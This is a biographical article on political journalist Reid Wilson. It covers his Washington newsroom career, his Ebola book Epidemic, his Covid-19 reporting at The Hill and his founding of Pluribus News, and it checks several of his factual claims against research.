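# Reid Wilson: political reporter and founder of Pluribus News

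## Wilson's career in Washington newsrooms, 2007 to 2016

Reid Wilson is an American political journalist who has written about elections, Congress and state government. In 2022 he founded Pluribus News, a digital outlet that covers public policy in all 50 states. It now appears among the newsrooms of State Affairs, a statehouse news and policy-tracking company. Before founding it, Wilson worked for about fifteen years at Washington publications, including The Hotline, The Washington Post and The Hill.

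Wilson covered the president and Congress, the main subjects of political news from Washington. In 2013 he also began covering state governments, at a time when newspapers were pulling reporters out of state capitals. For much of his career he wrote for people who work in politics, whose employers will pay a good deal to get information early.

### Tip sheets and the statehouse beat

A tip sheet is a short daily briefing, usually emailed, for people who work in politics. It collects new polls, campaign news and the day's expected events, so that a congressional aide or lobbyist can read it before their first meeting.

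The Hotline was an early example, started in 1987 by Doug Bailey, a Republican consultant, and Roger Craver, a Democratic direct-mail expert. Bailey had given up campaign work because he disliked how negative politics had become, according to PBS NewsHour's *Remembering Doug Bailey* (2013). At the time, political insiders followed distant races largely by telephoning each other. The Hotline put the same information into one document of about 20 pages, which subscribers downloaded by modem. *The Presidential Campaign Hotline*, an article for librarians from the service's first year or so, lists the contents as news highlights, tables of polls, the candidates' media schedules, and up to 200 unedited words a day from each presidential campaign. Reporters and analysts subscribed first, followed by political action committees, corporations, foreign embassies and universities. Researchers at the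 University of North Carolina were already studying whether political news would become more uniform and less regional once every reporter read the same digest.

National Journal, a Washington publisher of political and policy news, bought The Hotline in 1996, according to the obituary post *Doug Bailey* (2013). Five years later, Feld reported in *Covering the Coverage* (2001) that the service had 25,000 subscribers, who paid as much as $5,900 a year. The staff read 700 daily newspapers online and taped 28 hours of television a day. Chuck Todd, then the executive editor, told Feld that The Hotline did not want to break stories and that it could take the place of a staffer or two. The second remark partly explains the price, since an office could subscribe instead of paying someone to read the papers.

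Some tip sheets are free to readers and sell advertising to companies that want the attention of people in government. Others sell both advertising and subscriptions. Punchbowl, a newer Washington newsletter that Columbia Journalism Review has profiled, sends its first edition soon after 6 a.m. and reserves its midday and evening editions for paying subscribers.

Covering state government means following 50 legislatures in 50 capitals, many of which sit for only a few months, whereas Congress meets in one city through most of the year. In the autumn of 2013, when Wilson was new to the subject, only six state legislatures were in regular session, according to Ballotpedia's *State Legislative Tracker* (2013). The states still pass a great many laws. Stateline's *Legislative Review 2013* (2013) contrasted a gridlocked Washington with a "torrent of new laws" from the states, especially from the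 37 that a single party dominated. A reporter in Congress may follow one bill for years and see it fail, while a statehouse reporter more often has to keep up with dozens of bills that pass in a few weeks and that hardly anyone has read.

Newspapers were losing full-time statehouse reporters while Wilson worked in Washington. Pew Research Center's *America's Shifting Statehouse Press* (2014) followed up on an industry magazine's earlier surveys of newspapers. The 220 papers that could be compared across all the surveys had 467 full-time statehouse reporters in 2003, 343 in 2009 and 303 in 2014, a fall of 35 percent. The comparison leaves out more than half of the people on the beat, because newspaper staff made up 43 percent of full-time statehouse reporters in 2014. Some of the others worked for online outlets and public broadcasters that had moved in as the papers cut back.

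### From RealClearPolitics to The Hotline

Wilson's first job in this period was at RealClearPolitics, a website known for its polling averages and daily selection of political commentary. The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, then hired Wilson as an online reporter. Adweek's *Reid Wilson Joins The Hill* quotes a notice in which the paper's editor in chief, Hugo Gurdon, told the staff that Wilson had made a name since joining RealClearPolitics "last year" and knew Congress and campaigns well. Wilson's job was to find original stories and to work with the web editor and bloggers to keep the site current. Adweek later dated Wilson's time at The Hill to 2008 and 2009, which puts the start at RealClearPolitics in 2007.

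By the summer of 2010, Wilson was on the staff of The Hotline. Adweek (2010) reported that ABC News hired The Hotline's editor in chief, Amy Walter, that July as its political director, starting August 16. Ron Fournier, the new editor in chief of National Journal, promoted Wilson to replace her and hired Josh Kraushaar from Politico as executive editor, according to Adweek's *NJ Takes Politico's Kraushaar, Promotes Wilson*. The promotion was a large step up for Wilson, who had been an online reporter the year before. When Walter took the job in 2007, National Journal's announcement, reproduced in Adweek's *Amy Walter Is New Hotline Editor in Chief*, described the editor as the publication's chief political voice, who would set its direction and manage nearly twenty writers and editors.

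Wilson took over The Hotline at a difficult time. An office membership cost $15,000 a year, while websites, blogs and Twitter offered much of the same material faster and for free. Kilgore (2010), in *Behind the Big Paywall*, took both points from a long Politico article on The Hotline's decline, and warned readers that Politico saw itself as the successor. Kilgore recalled that political Washington used to stop shortly before noon to wait for The Hotline to arrive by fax.

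National Journal responded by making more of its stories free, about a quarter of them, when it relaunched its website in October 2010, according to Nieman Lab's *National Journal relaunch tests free/pay content strategy* (2010). David Beard, the online editor, explained which stories would be free with a hypothetical example about Christine O'Donnell, then a Senate candidate in Delaware. A story about her winning the seat would be free, but one about her later becoming chair of an agriculture subcommittee would go to subscribers, because only people who cared about the workings of government would want it. Beard also planned about 40 email newsletters, about ten of them free.

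The relaunch changed the company around Wilson a good deal. *The 40-Year-Old Startup* (Deahl, 2011) found that nearly half of the newsroom's roughly 100 people had arrived within a year, and that the weekly magazine's circulation rose to 15,000 by late January 2011, after falling by almost a tenth from 12,360 in late 2007. Those circulation figures are for the magazine, and it is harder to say how The Hotline did under Wilson. National Journal and Politico had also moved into each other's markets. In February 2011 Politico, whose journalism had until then been free, started a subscription service at $2,495 a year for one reader and one policy area.

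Wilson's biography on the *About Us* page of Pluribus News, his own company, lists an undated post as Tony Coelho Adjunct Professor at George Washington University's Graduate School of Political Management. It also says that Comedy Central named him "The Greatest Political Mind of Our Time" in 2012, but doesn't explain why.

### GovBeat

In 2013 The Washington Post hired Wilson as a staff writer to lead GovBeat, a new blog on state politics and policy, and Kraushaar succeeded him at The Hotline, as Adweek's *Kraushaar In, Wilson Out* reported. The Post's political blogger Chris Cillizza had earlier asked readers to recommend the best local blogs on state politics, and the company built a network of state-focused blogs from the idea, according to Adweek's *The Washington Post Co. Adds State-Focused Blogs*.

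The blog's best-known post, published in November 2013, was about a map. Colin Woodard, a journalist in Maine, had divided North America into eleven regional cultures in his 2011 book *American Nations*. *Up in Arms*, his new article in Tufts Magazine, used the same argument to explain why some parts of the United States are more violent than others. Woodard argues that different groups of colonists settled different parts of the continent, brought their own ideas about honor, authority and government, and spread inland in separate bands. Later immigrants adopted the culture they found, he says, so the old differences survived. He traces Yankeedom to the Calvinists of Massachusetts Bay, the Deep South to English slaveholders from Barbados, and Greater Appalachia to settlers from the war-torn borderlands of Northern Ireland, northern England and lowland Scotland.

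Woodard's figures for 2010 show just over 4 deaths from assault per 100,000 people in the northeastern states and more than 7 in the southern ones. In Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama the rate was above 10. Woodard acknowledges that this evidence is limited because most research on violence counts by state, while the borders of the eleven nations follow counties. In one county-level study that Woodard cites, Robert Baller of the University of Iowa and two colleagues found that white men killed each other in arguments at significantly higher rates in southern counties that Scots-Irish settlers had dominated in 1850 than in other counties in the Old South. That fits the theory, though it tests only one of the borders on the map.

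Woodard devised the nations, their boundaries and the historical argument, with credit to earlier writers such as Kevin Phillips and Joel Garreau, who had drawn their own regional maps. Wilson described the scheme for newspaper readers. Puerto Rico Report's *11 American Nations?*, which discussed the post in connection with Puerto Rico's status, presents it as Wilson's description of nations that exist "according to Colin Woodard."

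The description reached far more people than the original. Woodard (2015), in *Business Insider on American Nations....twice*, recalled that the Tufts article and a newly colored version of the map were already drawing interest when Wilson's post went up, and that the post drew millions of hits in its first week. The book climbed to number 50 among all books on Amazon. In July 2015, about twenty months after publication, Wilson's article rose again to first place on the Post's most-read list. Woodard gives no source for the number of hits and, with a book to sell, had reason to overstate it, but columnists from Oregon to Texas did write about whether the map had their region right. Woodard (2013) noted at the time that few of them had been able to read the book before their deadlines, so they worked from the Post and Tufts articles, and at least one criticized the book for things it expressly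 does not say.

It was an odd success for a blog about state government, because Woodard argues that state borders are the wrong lines to look at.

In a more typical post for the blog, in January 2014, Wilson asked readers to name the best reporters covering legislatures and governors in each state. He published the list a week later. Readers, journalists and a few lawmakers sent in names, and most of the lawmakers asked for anonymity to avoid appearing to play favorites, according to the Post's explanation as quoted in PoliticsPA's *Sy Snyder Named Best State Capitol Reporter by WaPo* (2014). Every reporter on the list had to have a Twitter account. Pennsylvania's entries included two reporters from The Philadelphia Inquirer, one from the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, one from a public broadcaster, and Sy Snyder, a pseudonym shared by the staff of the website PoliticsPA. Wilson also listed O.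 Kay Henderson of Radio Iowa in Iowa and Anne Galloway, founder of the nonprofit news site VTDigger, in Vermont.

The list was useful as a directory. One writer in Washington cannot cover 50 statehouses in person, and the list showed whom to follow in each, with links to their Twitter feeds. It was not worth much as a ranking, because anyone could nominate a friend.

### Read In

Ahead of the 2014 elections, while still covering the states for GovBeat, Wilson began a morning newsletter for the Post called "Read In." He said in an interview for Adweek's *A New Morning Ritual?* that it was for members of Congress and their staff, lobbyists, campaign workers, "anyone who practices professional politics." It would come out at 8 a.m. every day and tell them what they needed to know before their first meeting or conference call. Wilson thanked his mentors at The Hotline for teaching him to get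 up at ungodly hours and start working.

A GovBeat post could interest anyone who lived in a state it described, and it did not date quickly. "Read In" was a morning read for a narrow profession, perhaps a few thousand people, and was out of date by lunchtime. Wilson wanted to bring some of GovBeat into "Read In". He told Adweek that people outside Washington were already arguing about voting rules, guns, gay marriage and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and that he wanted political Washington to hear more of those arguments. He also called the states 50 "laboratories of democracy" where one could compare the effects of each party's policies.

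The Post aimed its later political newsletter, The Daily 202, at a broader audience. James Hohmann started it in 2015, and it grew to reach hundreds of thousands of readers, many of them outside Washington, according to Axios' *Olivier Knox to take over Washington Post's "Daily 202" newsletter* (2021).

### Morning Consult

Wilson left the Post in 2015 for Morning Consult, a company that combined news with opinion polling. Michael Ramlet had started it in college as an email about health care and began building it into a media company in 2013. By the time it hired Wilson, it claimed to reach 150,000 people in politics and policy through briefings on health, energy, finance and technology.

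HuffPost reported that the company planned to add Congress to those subjects. Wilson would launch and edit the new section and serve as chief political correspondent, joining a newsroom of eight full-time reporters. With so small a staff, the company could not match larger rivals story for story. It planned to stand out by using its own weekly national polls of 2,000 registered voters, which Wilson said would let it "spot trends before they develop into the next big story." He called the company "the next generation of Hotline."

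Unlike The Hotline, Morning Consult made its money from advertisements in its newsletters and from sponsored polls, which it had only recently introduced. Ramlet said that strong advertising sales in the health care briefing had prompted the company to expand into covering Congress. He had also advised Republicans on policy and owned a second firm, Paragon Insights, that polled privately for partisan clients. He told HuffPost that Morning Consult's coverage had always been nonpartisan.

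A national poll of 2,000 voters, if treated as a random sample, has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But if those voters are spread evenly over the states, there are only 40 in each, far too few to show who is ahead in a state primary.

Fortune's *Reid Wilson* page lists twelve articles published between March 11 and May 25, 2016, under the joint byline of Wilson and Morning Consult. Most follow the presidential race. Only "Heroin Epidemic Vexes Senate Election Campaigns," from March, has a headline about Congress, although the articles Fortune ran are not necessarily a fair sample of what he wrote. "Hillary Clinton Is Poised for Victory in Kentucky and Oregon Primaries" appeared on May 16. The next day, Clinton won Kentucky by less than half a percentage point and lost Oregon to Bernie Sanders by a wide margin. According to an April headline, Wisconsin was likely to put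 Republicans on the path to a contested convention. The convention was not contested, because Donald Trump had enough delegates well before the party met. Editors usually write headlines, and these may have been firmer than the articles.

Wilson's next move was back to The Hill, this time as a national correspondent.

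## Epidemic, his book on Ebola, and his Covid-19 reporting at The Hill

Wilson probably rejoined The Hill as national correspondent in mid-2016, since his last Morning Consult articles in Fortune date from late May. The paper announced the hire in an item by Joe Concha, another recent arrival, and Adweek treated the two as typical of how Washington reporters move between news outlets. Wilson continued to write about the states, and in August and September 2017 The Hill published his stories on the South's emergence as a swing region, the Democrats' decline in Missouri, and places the economic recovery had not reached.

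Wilson's book *Epidemic* (2018), published the following spring, describes the Ebola outbreak that began in Guinea in December 2013 and spread through Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola is a virus that causes a severe, often fatal fever and spreads through contact with the blood or other body fluids of someone who has it. The outbreak sickened more than 28,000 people and killed 11,310, according to the review of *Epidemic* in Kirkus Reviews.

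### The book

The 20 chapters follow events roughly in order, from a village in Guinea to Lagos, Dallas and the White House, and end with "The Next Outbreak." Wilson drew on interviews with American public health officials, as getAbstract's *Epidemic* notes, and with volunteers such as Craig Spencer, a New York doctor who caught Ebola while working for Doctors Without Borders. To describe the first cases, he used scientific papers, including a report by 31 scientists in the New England Journal of Medicine.

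His sources affected the book's balance. Nicolas van de Walle pointed out in Foreign Affairs that much of it takes place in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had usually sent a dozen or two people to an outbreak. This time it sent more than 1,400, some of them two or three times, and worked mainly in Liberia, while Britain concentrated on Sierra Leone and France on Guinea. President Obama also sent about 3,000 troops, who built treatment units.

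In September 2014, Thomas Eric Duncan flew from Liberia to Dallas and fell ill there. Members of Congress called for a ban on travelers from West Africa. Wilson opposes such bans, arguing that doctors and soldiers will not go to help if they cannot get home. Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer and former White House aide, as "Ebola czar" to coordinate the response. The Kirkus reviewer calls the appointment Obama's critical move and credits Klain with heading off counterproductive measures.

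Hospitals worried about losing business after patients stayed away from the Dallas hospital that treated Duncan. When Spencer fell ill in New York that October, the CDC gave Bellevue Hospital extensive support, partly to show other hospitals that they would get help if they had an Ebola patient. Wilson says that four American facilities could treat such a patient in isolation before the epidemic, and more than 50 could by 2018.

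Kirkus called Wilson's *Epidemic* important and "oddly exhilarating," and found it refreshing to read about American volunteers at a time of nativism. The publisher's page for the paperback (2020) quotes Foreign Affairs calling it excellent and CHOICE, a review magazine for academic libraries, calling it thrilling. These reviewers were judging the story and its lessons, but researchers who studied the epidemic have since published enough to check several of Wilson's claims.

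### A late diagnosis

Wilson begins his explanation of the disaster with how long it took to identify the virus. The book's first chapter, *Emile* (Brookings, 2017), is about Emile Ouamouno, a two-year-old in Meliandou, a village of 31 houses near where Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone meet. Emile used to play near a hollow tree full of bats, and died on December 6, 2013. Investigators later caught 88 bats and found no sign of the virus, so Wilson calls a bat the probable source and does not specify the species.

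Emile's mother, sister and grandmother died within weeks. Hundreds of mourners came to the grandmother's funeral, where custom required them to wash the body, and her sister took the virus home to another village. A nurse who had given the grandmother a bed carried the virus to Macenta, a town of almost 90,000 people.

On January 24, 2014, a doctor in a nearby village reported the deaths as cholera, which had killed people in the area two years earlier. A team from Guinea and the World Health Organization (WHO) visited Meliandou and agreed. Alexis Traore, a doctor at the hospital in the nearest city, was less sure because his patients had fevers, which he did not expect with cholera. He ordered tests for nine of them, and seven came back positive for cholera. Wilson explains that the hospital used very sensitive tests so that treatment could start early, but these produced many false positives.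 Investigators then settled on Lassa fever, which is carried by rats and common in West Africa.

In March, two specialists concluded from written descriptions of the cases that the disease was Ebola. Michel Van Herp of Doctors Without Borders thought the illness looked worse than Lassa. Pierre Formenty, WHO's Ebola expert, ruled out Lassa because people were catching the disease at funerals, and he understood that Lassa does not spread from the dead. He ruled out Marburg, a close relative of Ebola, because it comes from bats that live in caves and people mostly catch it in underground mines, whereas Guinea's mines are open pits. Laboratories in France tested blood samples, and WHO confirmed the virus on March 22, fifteen weeks after Emile's death. Its first report, three days later, listed 86 cases and 59 deaths.

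Wilson writes that nobody had ever found Ebola anywhere close to Guinea, which is not quite right. In 1994 a scientist caught a different species of the virus in Ivory Coast, which borders Guinea. In *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, the historian Honigsbaum (2017) also cites a 1982 paper that reported Ebola antibodies in patients at a hospital in Liberia, just across the border from Guinea. A village doctor could hardly have known of either, but at least one leading Ebola specialist at the CDC knew of the 1982 paper, so the outbreak was less of a surprise than the chapter suggests.

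### Traders, governments and WHO

Earlier outbreaks had mostly died out in remote places, but this one spread. In *When a Virus Hops on a Plane*, a 2018 WhoWhatWhy podcast interview, Wilson attributed the difference to trade. Most earlier outbreaks occurred in the Congo River basin, where travel is slow, so the virus tends to stay in the village where it starts. West Africans, however, routinely cross borders and take goods to the capitals. A trader with a fever reached Conakry, Guinea's capital, on the day the blood samples left for France.

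Good evidence supports this part of the explanation. *Exposure Patterns Driving Ebola Transmission in West Africa* (Agua-Agum, Ariyarajah and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 19,618 confirmed and probable cases. Health workers had asked patients which sick or dead people they had been near before falling ill. The odds that a patient would name a particular person were 1.7 times as high if that person had traveled outside their village before getting sick, and about 2.5 times as high for contact at a funeral.

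Wilson also blames distrust between rural people and the distant capitals. He told WhoWhatWhy that descendants of American slaves made up most of the central governments. His claim has some basis in Liberia, which Black settlers from the United States founded, but it does not describe Guinea, a former French colony.

Wilson then turns to WHO, which needs a government's invitation to send a team. He says tourism ministers in the three countries did not want the outbreak widely known. WHO also lacked practical resources, such as a list of doctors who could leave at once and contractors who could fly in body bags and chlorine. The first foreign teams arrived in March and April, but the full-scale response did not begin until August.

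Honigsbaum, who used internal WHO documents and interviews, explains the delay differently, though some of his evidence supports Wilson. In June 2014 Keiji Fukuda, an assistant director general, warned in a briefing note that declaring an international emergency "could be seen as a hostile act" and might harm cooperation with the affected countries. WHO did not declare one until August 8. But Honigsbaum gives more weight to experts' beliefs about Ebola. By 2014 most thought of it as an illness of remote forests that basic hygiene would contain. WHO's rules required it to declare an emergency for a new strain of influenza or for polio, but left Ebola to officials' judgment.

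The CDC made the same mistake. Pierre Rollin, one of its leading Ebola experts, came back from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. The CDC does not depend on Guinea as WHO depends on its members, so Wilson's explanation, deference to a member state, cannot fully account for the mistake. It explains WHO's public caution better than it explains why so few experts were alarmed in private.

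### Contact tracing and burials

In Wilson's telling, very old methods stopped the virus, including contact tracing, which means finding everyone a patient has been near, watching them until the danger has passed, and isolating any who fall ill. Contact tracing had led investigators back to Emile, and during the epidemic it showed responders where the next cases would probably appear. Agua-Agum and colleagues had no data to measure the effect of contact tracing.

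Burials were harder because a body is most infectious around the time of death and families expected to wash it. Wilson told WhoWhatWhy that "anthropology matters as much as the hard sciences." A burial team with enough chlorine could still fail if the family hid the body or buried it themselves. So the teams learned to talk with relatives about who the dead person had been and what awaited them in the afterlife, then disinfected and removed the body in full view. Global Communities, an American charity that had been digging latrines in Liberian villages, turned its sanitation crews into burial teams because they already knew the villagers.

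In Sierra Leone, the Christian charity World Vision worked with imams and ministers, who stood side by side to tell their congregations how to stay safe. Wilson says that none of the roughly 56,000 children the charity sponsored there caught Ebola. At the country's average infection rate, a group that size would have had several dozen cases. The figure is striking if the charity's records were accurate, though its projects may have been in less affected districts.

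Wilson also said in the interview that about 70 percent of all Ebola transmissions came from contact with dead bodies. That is too high for the epidemic as a whole. In data from Agua-Agum and colleagues, patients reported 9,711 contacts with possible sources of infection, about a quarter of them at funerals. The researchers estimate that 44 percent of the non-funeral contacts with people who died took place on or after the day of death. Even if everyone the patients named had died, these contacts and the funeral contacts would together make up only about 58 percent of the total. This ceiling is rough because only a third of patients reported any contact, and a reported contact is not always the one that caused the infection.

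The number does fit some places and times. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a review of the epidemic, links 60 percent of new infections in Guinea in August 2014 to funeral practices, and 80 percent in Sierra Leone that November to traditional burials.

The evidence supports Wilson's advice about burials better than it supports his percentage. Agua-Agum and colleagues found that in Liberia and Sierra Leone the virus spread faster in districts where more patients reported going to a funeral. They found no such link in Guinea, and they warn that other control measures may have improved at the same time. *Secondary Infections with Ebola Virus in Rural Communities, Liberia and Guinea, 2014–2015* reports that patients isolated before they died led to 88 percent fewer further infections. Some of that difference probably comes from the last days of illness, when relatives nurse patients at home,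 so safe burial alone would not have been enough.

### What he expected in 2018 and what he said in 2020

While promoting the book, Wilson warned that another deadly epidemic was only a matter of time and would likely be caused by a strain of influenza, according to WAMU (2018). He told WhoWhatWhy that the next one would spread easily between people and kill a large share of them, and asked whether WHO would be ready for "the next SARS." Covid-19 did spread easily, and it is caused by a close relative of the SARS virus he had mentioned, but he had expected something deadlier. In 2020 he put Covid-19's fatality rate at around half a percent, against the 2.5 percent he had cited for the 1918 influenza.

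Wilson also warned about funding for disease surveillance abroad, which the United States had paid for after the Ebola epidemic. In 2018 he said that the CDC would have to cut back in 39 of 49 countries when the money ran out, and that the Trump administration wanted to take back about $250 million of the Ebola funds. Two years later, in an interview with his colleague Steve Clemons for The Hill's *Coronavirus Report*, he said that the money had run out and that some of the researchers it paid for had worked in Wuhan. If they had been able to continue, he said, "maybe" they would have caught the new virus earlier.

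In *The Ebola superhighway*, his report for The Hill on a May 2018 outbreak in Congo, Wilson noted that officials had taken about a month to spot the virus, even though Congo had seen eight earlier outbreaks and WHO had reorganized itself to respond faster. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told him that the response had improved but that rapid detection had not improved much. A new virus that caused pneumonia-like symptoms in winter would have been even harder to notice.

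Wilson's view of how well his own country could handle an epidemic changed. In 2018 he said that the global health system was only as strong as its weakest link, and he looked for the weak links mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2020 he was saying that some developing countries were better placed than rich ones, because they could not afford expensive treatments and had kept up contact tracing and isolation. In Roll Call's *What we learned, or didn’t, from the Ebola crisis*, he said of the American response that "we did basically everything that was on the 'don't' list." The 50 hospitals he had counted as progress could each isolate a few Ebola patients, but in early May 2020 the United States was confirming about 25,000 coronavirus cases a day.

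In his interview with Clemons, from about July 2020, Wilson repeated an estimate by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, that a vaccine might be widely available in 12 to 18 months. Wilson called this very ambitious and said it would shatter the record of four years, set by the mumps vaccine. He was right about the record, but the mumps vaccine dates from the 1960s, not the 1950s as he said. Even the Ebola vaccine, developed in a hurry, took five years from its first human trial to approval, compared with the usual 10 to 15, according to *Applying lessons from the Ebola vaccine experience for SARS-CoV-2*. British and American regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genome.

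Wilson was wrong about where the Ebola vaccine came from. He said that the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had produced the first big treatment and licensed it to the people who made the vaccine. Herder, Graham and Gold (2020), in *From discovery to delivery*, traced the vaccine through more than 1,600 pages of Canadian government records. Heinz Feldmann and colleagues created it at Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, and the Canadian government applied for a patent in 2002. Canada licensed it in 2010 to a small company in Iowa, which sublicensed it to the drug maker Merck in November 2014.

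The Army institute received the vaccine from Canada in 2005 for non-commercial research. It later tested the vaccine in animals, and another Army institute ran an early human trial. USAMRDC says Army scientists played "a key role" in development, but another of its pages, *Ebola Vaccine Appears Effective, WRAIR Publishes Findings in NEJM*, states that Canada's public health agency developed the vaccine. Herder and colleagues also reach Wilson's larger conclusion that the private sector should not get too much credit. The vaccine works against only one species of Ebola. When the rarer Bundibugyo strain broke out in Congo in 2026, no approved vaccine existed for it, and officials struggled to trace thousands of possible contacts, as UNMC's *Ebola Outbreak in Congo Accelerates Faster Than Response Efforts* (2026) reported.

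Wilson said that masks cut transmission by about 85 percent and that "the science is in," but his figure does not hold up. He said a simple bandanna could mean that 1,000 cases grew to 5,000 in a month instead of 30,000 or 40,000. That example does not match the percentage, because if each infected person would otherwise infect two or three others, an 85 percent cut would reduce that to less than half a new infection per person, and the outbreak would shrink.

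The number resembles one in a review that Chu and colleagues had published in The Lancet that June. They pooled observational studies, largely of SARS and a related disease, MERS, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Abaluck and colleagues later ran a large randomized trial in Bangladesh. Promoting masks there raised the share of people wearing them by 29 percentage points and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. Infections would presumably have fallen further if everyone had worn a mask, but the trial found no clear benefit from cloth masks, the type most like a bandanna.

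Wilson was less careful with numbers when speaking than when writing. He told Clemons that a few thousand people had caught Ebola in modern history, but his own book is about an epidemic of more than 28,000 cases.

### Covid-19 in the states

At The Hill, Wilson covered the pandemic largely as a story about state governments. In *States build contact tracing armies to crush coronavirus*, which ASCP's *States Aim To Build Contact Tracer “Armies” To Battle Coronavirus* (2020) dates to May 10, he described how states were trying to find people who had been near a patient. California planned to train 10,000 state employees. Massachusetts and Ohio had brought in Partners in Health, a nonprofit that began its work in Haiti. Washington, West Virginia, Iowa, North Dakota and Rhode Island were using the National Guard, and 1,200 state employees in Utah had volunteered.

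He compared this with Ebola, noting that tracing had worked in three of the poorest countries on Earth. In the second half of the article, which was less hopeful than the headline, Wilson explained why tracing might not work in the United States yet. Tracers can keep up only when new cases are few and test results come back quickly, and the country was testing about 250,000 people a day, far short of what was needed. Two weeks earlier, Cassidy and Dearen (2020) had found in *Many states fall short of mandate to track virus exposure* that many states could not keep up with their caseloads.

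By the summer he was following the virus from the first cities it had hit into Florida, Arizona and Texas. He told Clemons that the huge numbers there were drawing attention away from serious outbreaks in Alabama, Mississippi and the Carolinas. He worried most about hospitals filling up, because people with heart attacks and strokes would then go untreated. He had seen the same thing in his research on West Africa, where patients with malaria stopped going to clinics during the Ebola epidemic.

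Clemons also asked who would gain politically over the next six months. Wilson said it would be the governors who listened to public health experts, and named the Republicans Larry Hogan of Maryland, Charlie Baker of Massachusetts and Chris Sununu of New Hampshire. Of them, only Sununu was on the ballot that November, and he won easily. But the other eight sitting governors who ran also kept their seats, including Mike Parson of Missouri, who had refused to issue a statewide mask order.

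## The founding of Pluribus News and its move into State Affairs

Wilson started Pluribus News after his second stint at The Hill. In *An Unblinking Focus on State News*, a 2023 podcast from the National Conference of State Legislatures, he said that his friends on Capitol Hill were 500 people covering one story, while he was one person covering 500.

### Empty seats in Sacramento

Wilson explains the need for Pluribus with a story from his time at The Washington Post. At a press briefing in Sacramento, California's capital, he found a placard on every seat naming a news outlet, but none for the Post. A friend from the Los Angeles Times told him to sit anywhere, because 70 percent of those outlets had closed or no longer sent anyone.

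Wilson gave that version to Peck in *Pluribus News Shines a Spotlight on All 50 Statehouses*, a December 2022 profile in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher. On the NCSL podcast, he said that half of the outlets had closed and another quarter had stopped coming. He also remembered Governor Jerry Brown presenting "a river of red ink" that day, although Brown had mostly closed the state's deficit by the time Wilson joined the Post in 2013. His accounts differ slightly, but newspapers were leaving the statehouses.

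Newspaper reporters kept leaving statehouses after 2014. Pew Research Center counted 245 full-time statehouse reporters at newspapers in 2022, down from 374 eight years earlier. Over the same period, nonprofit newsrooms went from 92 statehouse reporters to 353, about half of them full-time. Because of that growth, the total across all newsrooms rose. The Hill's *Number of reporters assigned to statehouses up double digits* put it at 1,761, an 11 percent increase, and Pew has since revised it to 1,724. Fewer than half of these reporters covered the statehouse full-time, down from more than half in 2014.

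California doesn't fit Wilson's story very well. According to Pew Research Center's *Statehouse press corps grows in most states with some notable exceptions* (2022), it was among the states that gained the most statehouse reporters after 2014, and the gain came from full-time jobs. The biggest losses were in Missouri, Texas, Idaho, Alaska and Washington, Wilson's home state.

Pew has not published a newer full count, but colleges have added reporters since then. The Center for Community News' *2025 Statehouse Reporting Data* (2025) lists 35 college-led statehouse reporting programs in 30 states, 11 of them new since 2023 or about to start. Wilson said in 2023 that coverage was past its low point.

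Pluribus's six journalists were too few to refill the press rooms. The publication set out to follow issues across state lines, which a reporter assigned to one legislature has little time to do. In Nieman Lab's *Pew's Stateline finds a new home with nonprofit States Newsroom* (2023), Stateline's executive editor, Scott Greenberger, said that a reporter in a single statehouse might not realize a bill there is part of something bigger. Stateline had been covering such trends for about two decades and gave its work away. Wilson would be competing with it, and he planned to make a living by selling to professionals.

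### The launch

Wilson consulted friends in advertising and public relations, raised seed money and began publishing Pluribus News on October 3, 2022. He had been looking for a name for a state-based publication for about ten years. He took "Pluribus" from *e pluribus unum*, "out of many, one," because the publication would cover the many.

The staff consisted of four reporters and two editors, Wilson and managing editor Kyle Trygstad, who had also once run The Hotline. The Pluribus News staff list shows that Wilson assigned each reporter an area of policy instead of a state capital. Sophie Quinton, who came from Stateline, covered the economy, taxes and regulation from Denver. Stephanie Akin covered health care, and Humberto Sanchez covered energy and the environment. Austin Jenkins, who had reported on Washington state's legislature for public radio for nearly two decades, covered infrastructure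 and "disruption." Wilson gave Peck cryptocurrency, cannabis and banking as examples of the "disruption" beat.

This arrangement suits an outlet that compares states. A bill on hospital prices in Indiana usually has more in common with one in Oregon than with Indiana's other bills that week, and a health care reporter will notice the resemblance. But nobody on the staff spends the whole session in one capitol. Wilson planned to make up for this with freelancers who had worked in the capitals and knew "who the players are." He told Peck that the shrinking of the press corps was terrible for democracy but gave him experienced people to hire.

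Pluribus would earn money from advertising, paid newsletter subscriptions and events. It also had a free newsletter. Wilson was glad that the business did not depend on maximizing clicks.

### Who reads it

Wilson estimated for Peck how many people might want Pluribus. His estimate included about 12,000 legislative staff, 50,000 registered lobbyists, and 40,000 people in corporate and government affairs, as well as the legislators themselves, of whom he later counted 7,386. He also hoped to reach governors' offices and state agencies.

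These are Wilson's round numbers for the size of the market, not a count of readers. They add up to about 109,000 people, more than four-fifths of them lobbyists and corporate staff. The true total is probably lower because some corporate staff are also registered lobbyists.

Legislators and their staff get all of the reporting for free. Wilson says he does this because he wants good ideas to spread, but it also makes business sense. Lobbyists subscribe to find out what legislators elsewhere are doing, and advertisers pay to reach legislators, so each legislator who reads Pluribus makes it easier to sell to everyone else. Wilson said that by August 2023 more than 1,500 legislators, or about one in five, were receiving the morning newsletter. Paid subscriptions were rising, but he called the growth "slow going."

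Wilson also gives his readership as the reason he stays out of partisan argument. "These are people with Rs and Ds after their names," he told Peck, and a liberal or conservative argument would shut off half of them. He added that he hoped he had a reputation as someone who just wants to tell the story. The first reason is commercial and perhaps more dependable, since it would still hold for an editor with strong political opinions.

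His readers influence which stories Pluribus covers, too. Wilson complained on the podcast that national outlets rarely notice a legislature unless it has angered Fox or MSNBC. He said Pluribus covers fights over abortion and transgender rights but spends most of its time on subjects like health care, energy and worker shortages, where legislators may want to copy each other. He described it as a substitute for NCSL's conferences during the rest of the year, where legislators can find their next big idea.

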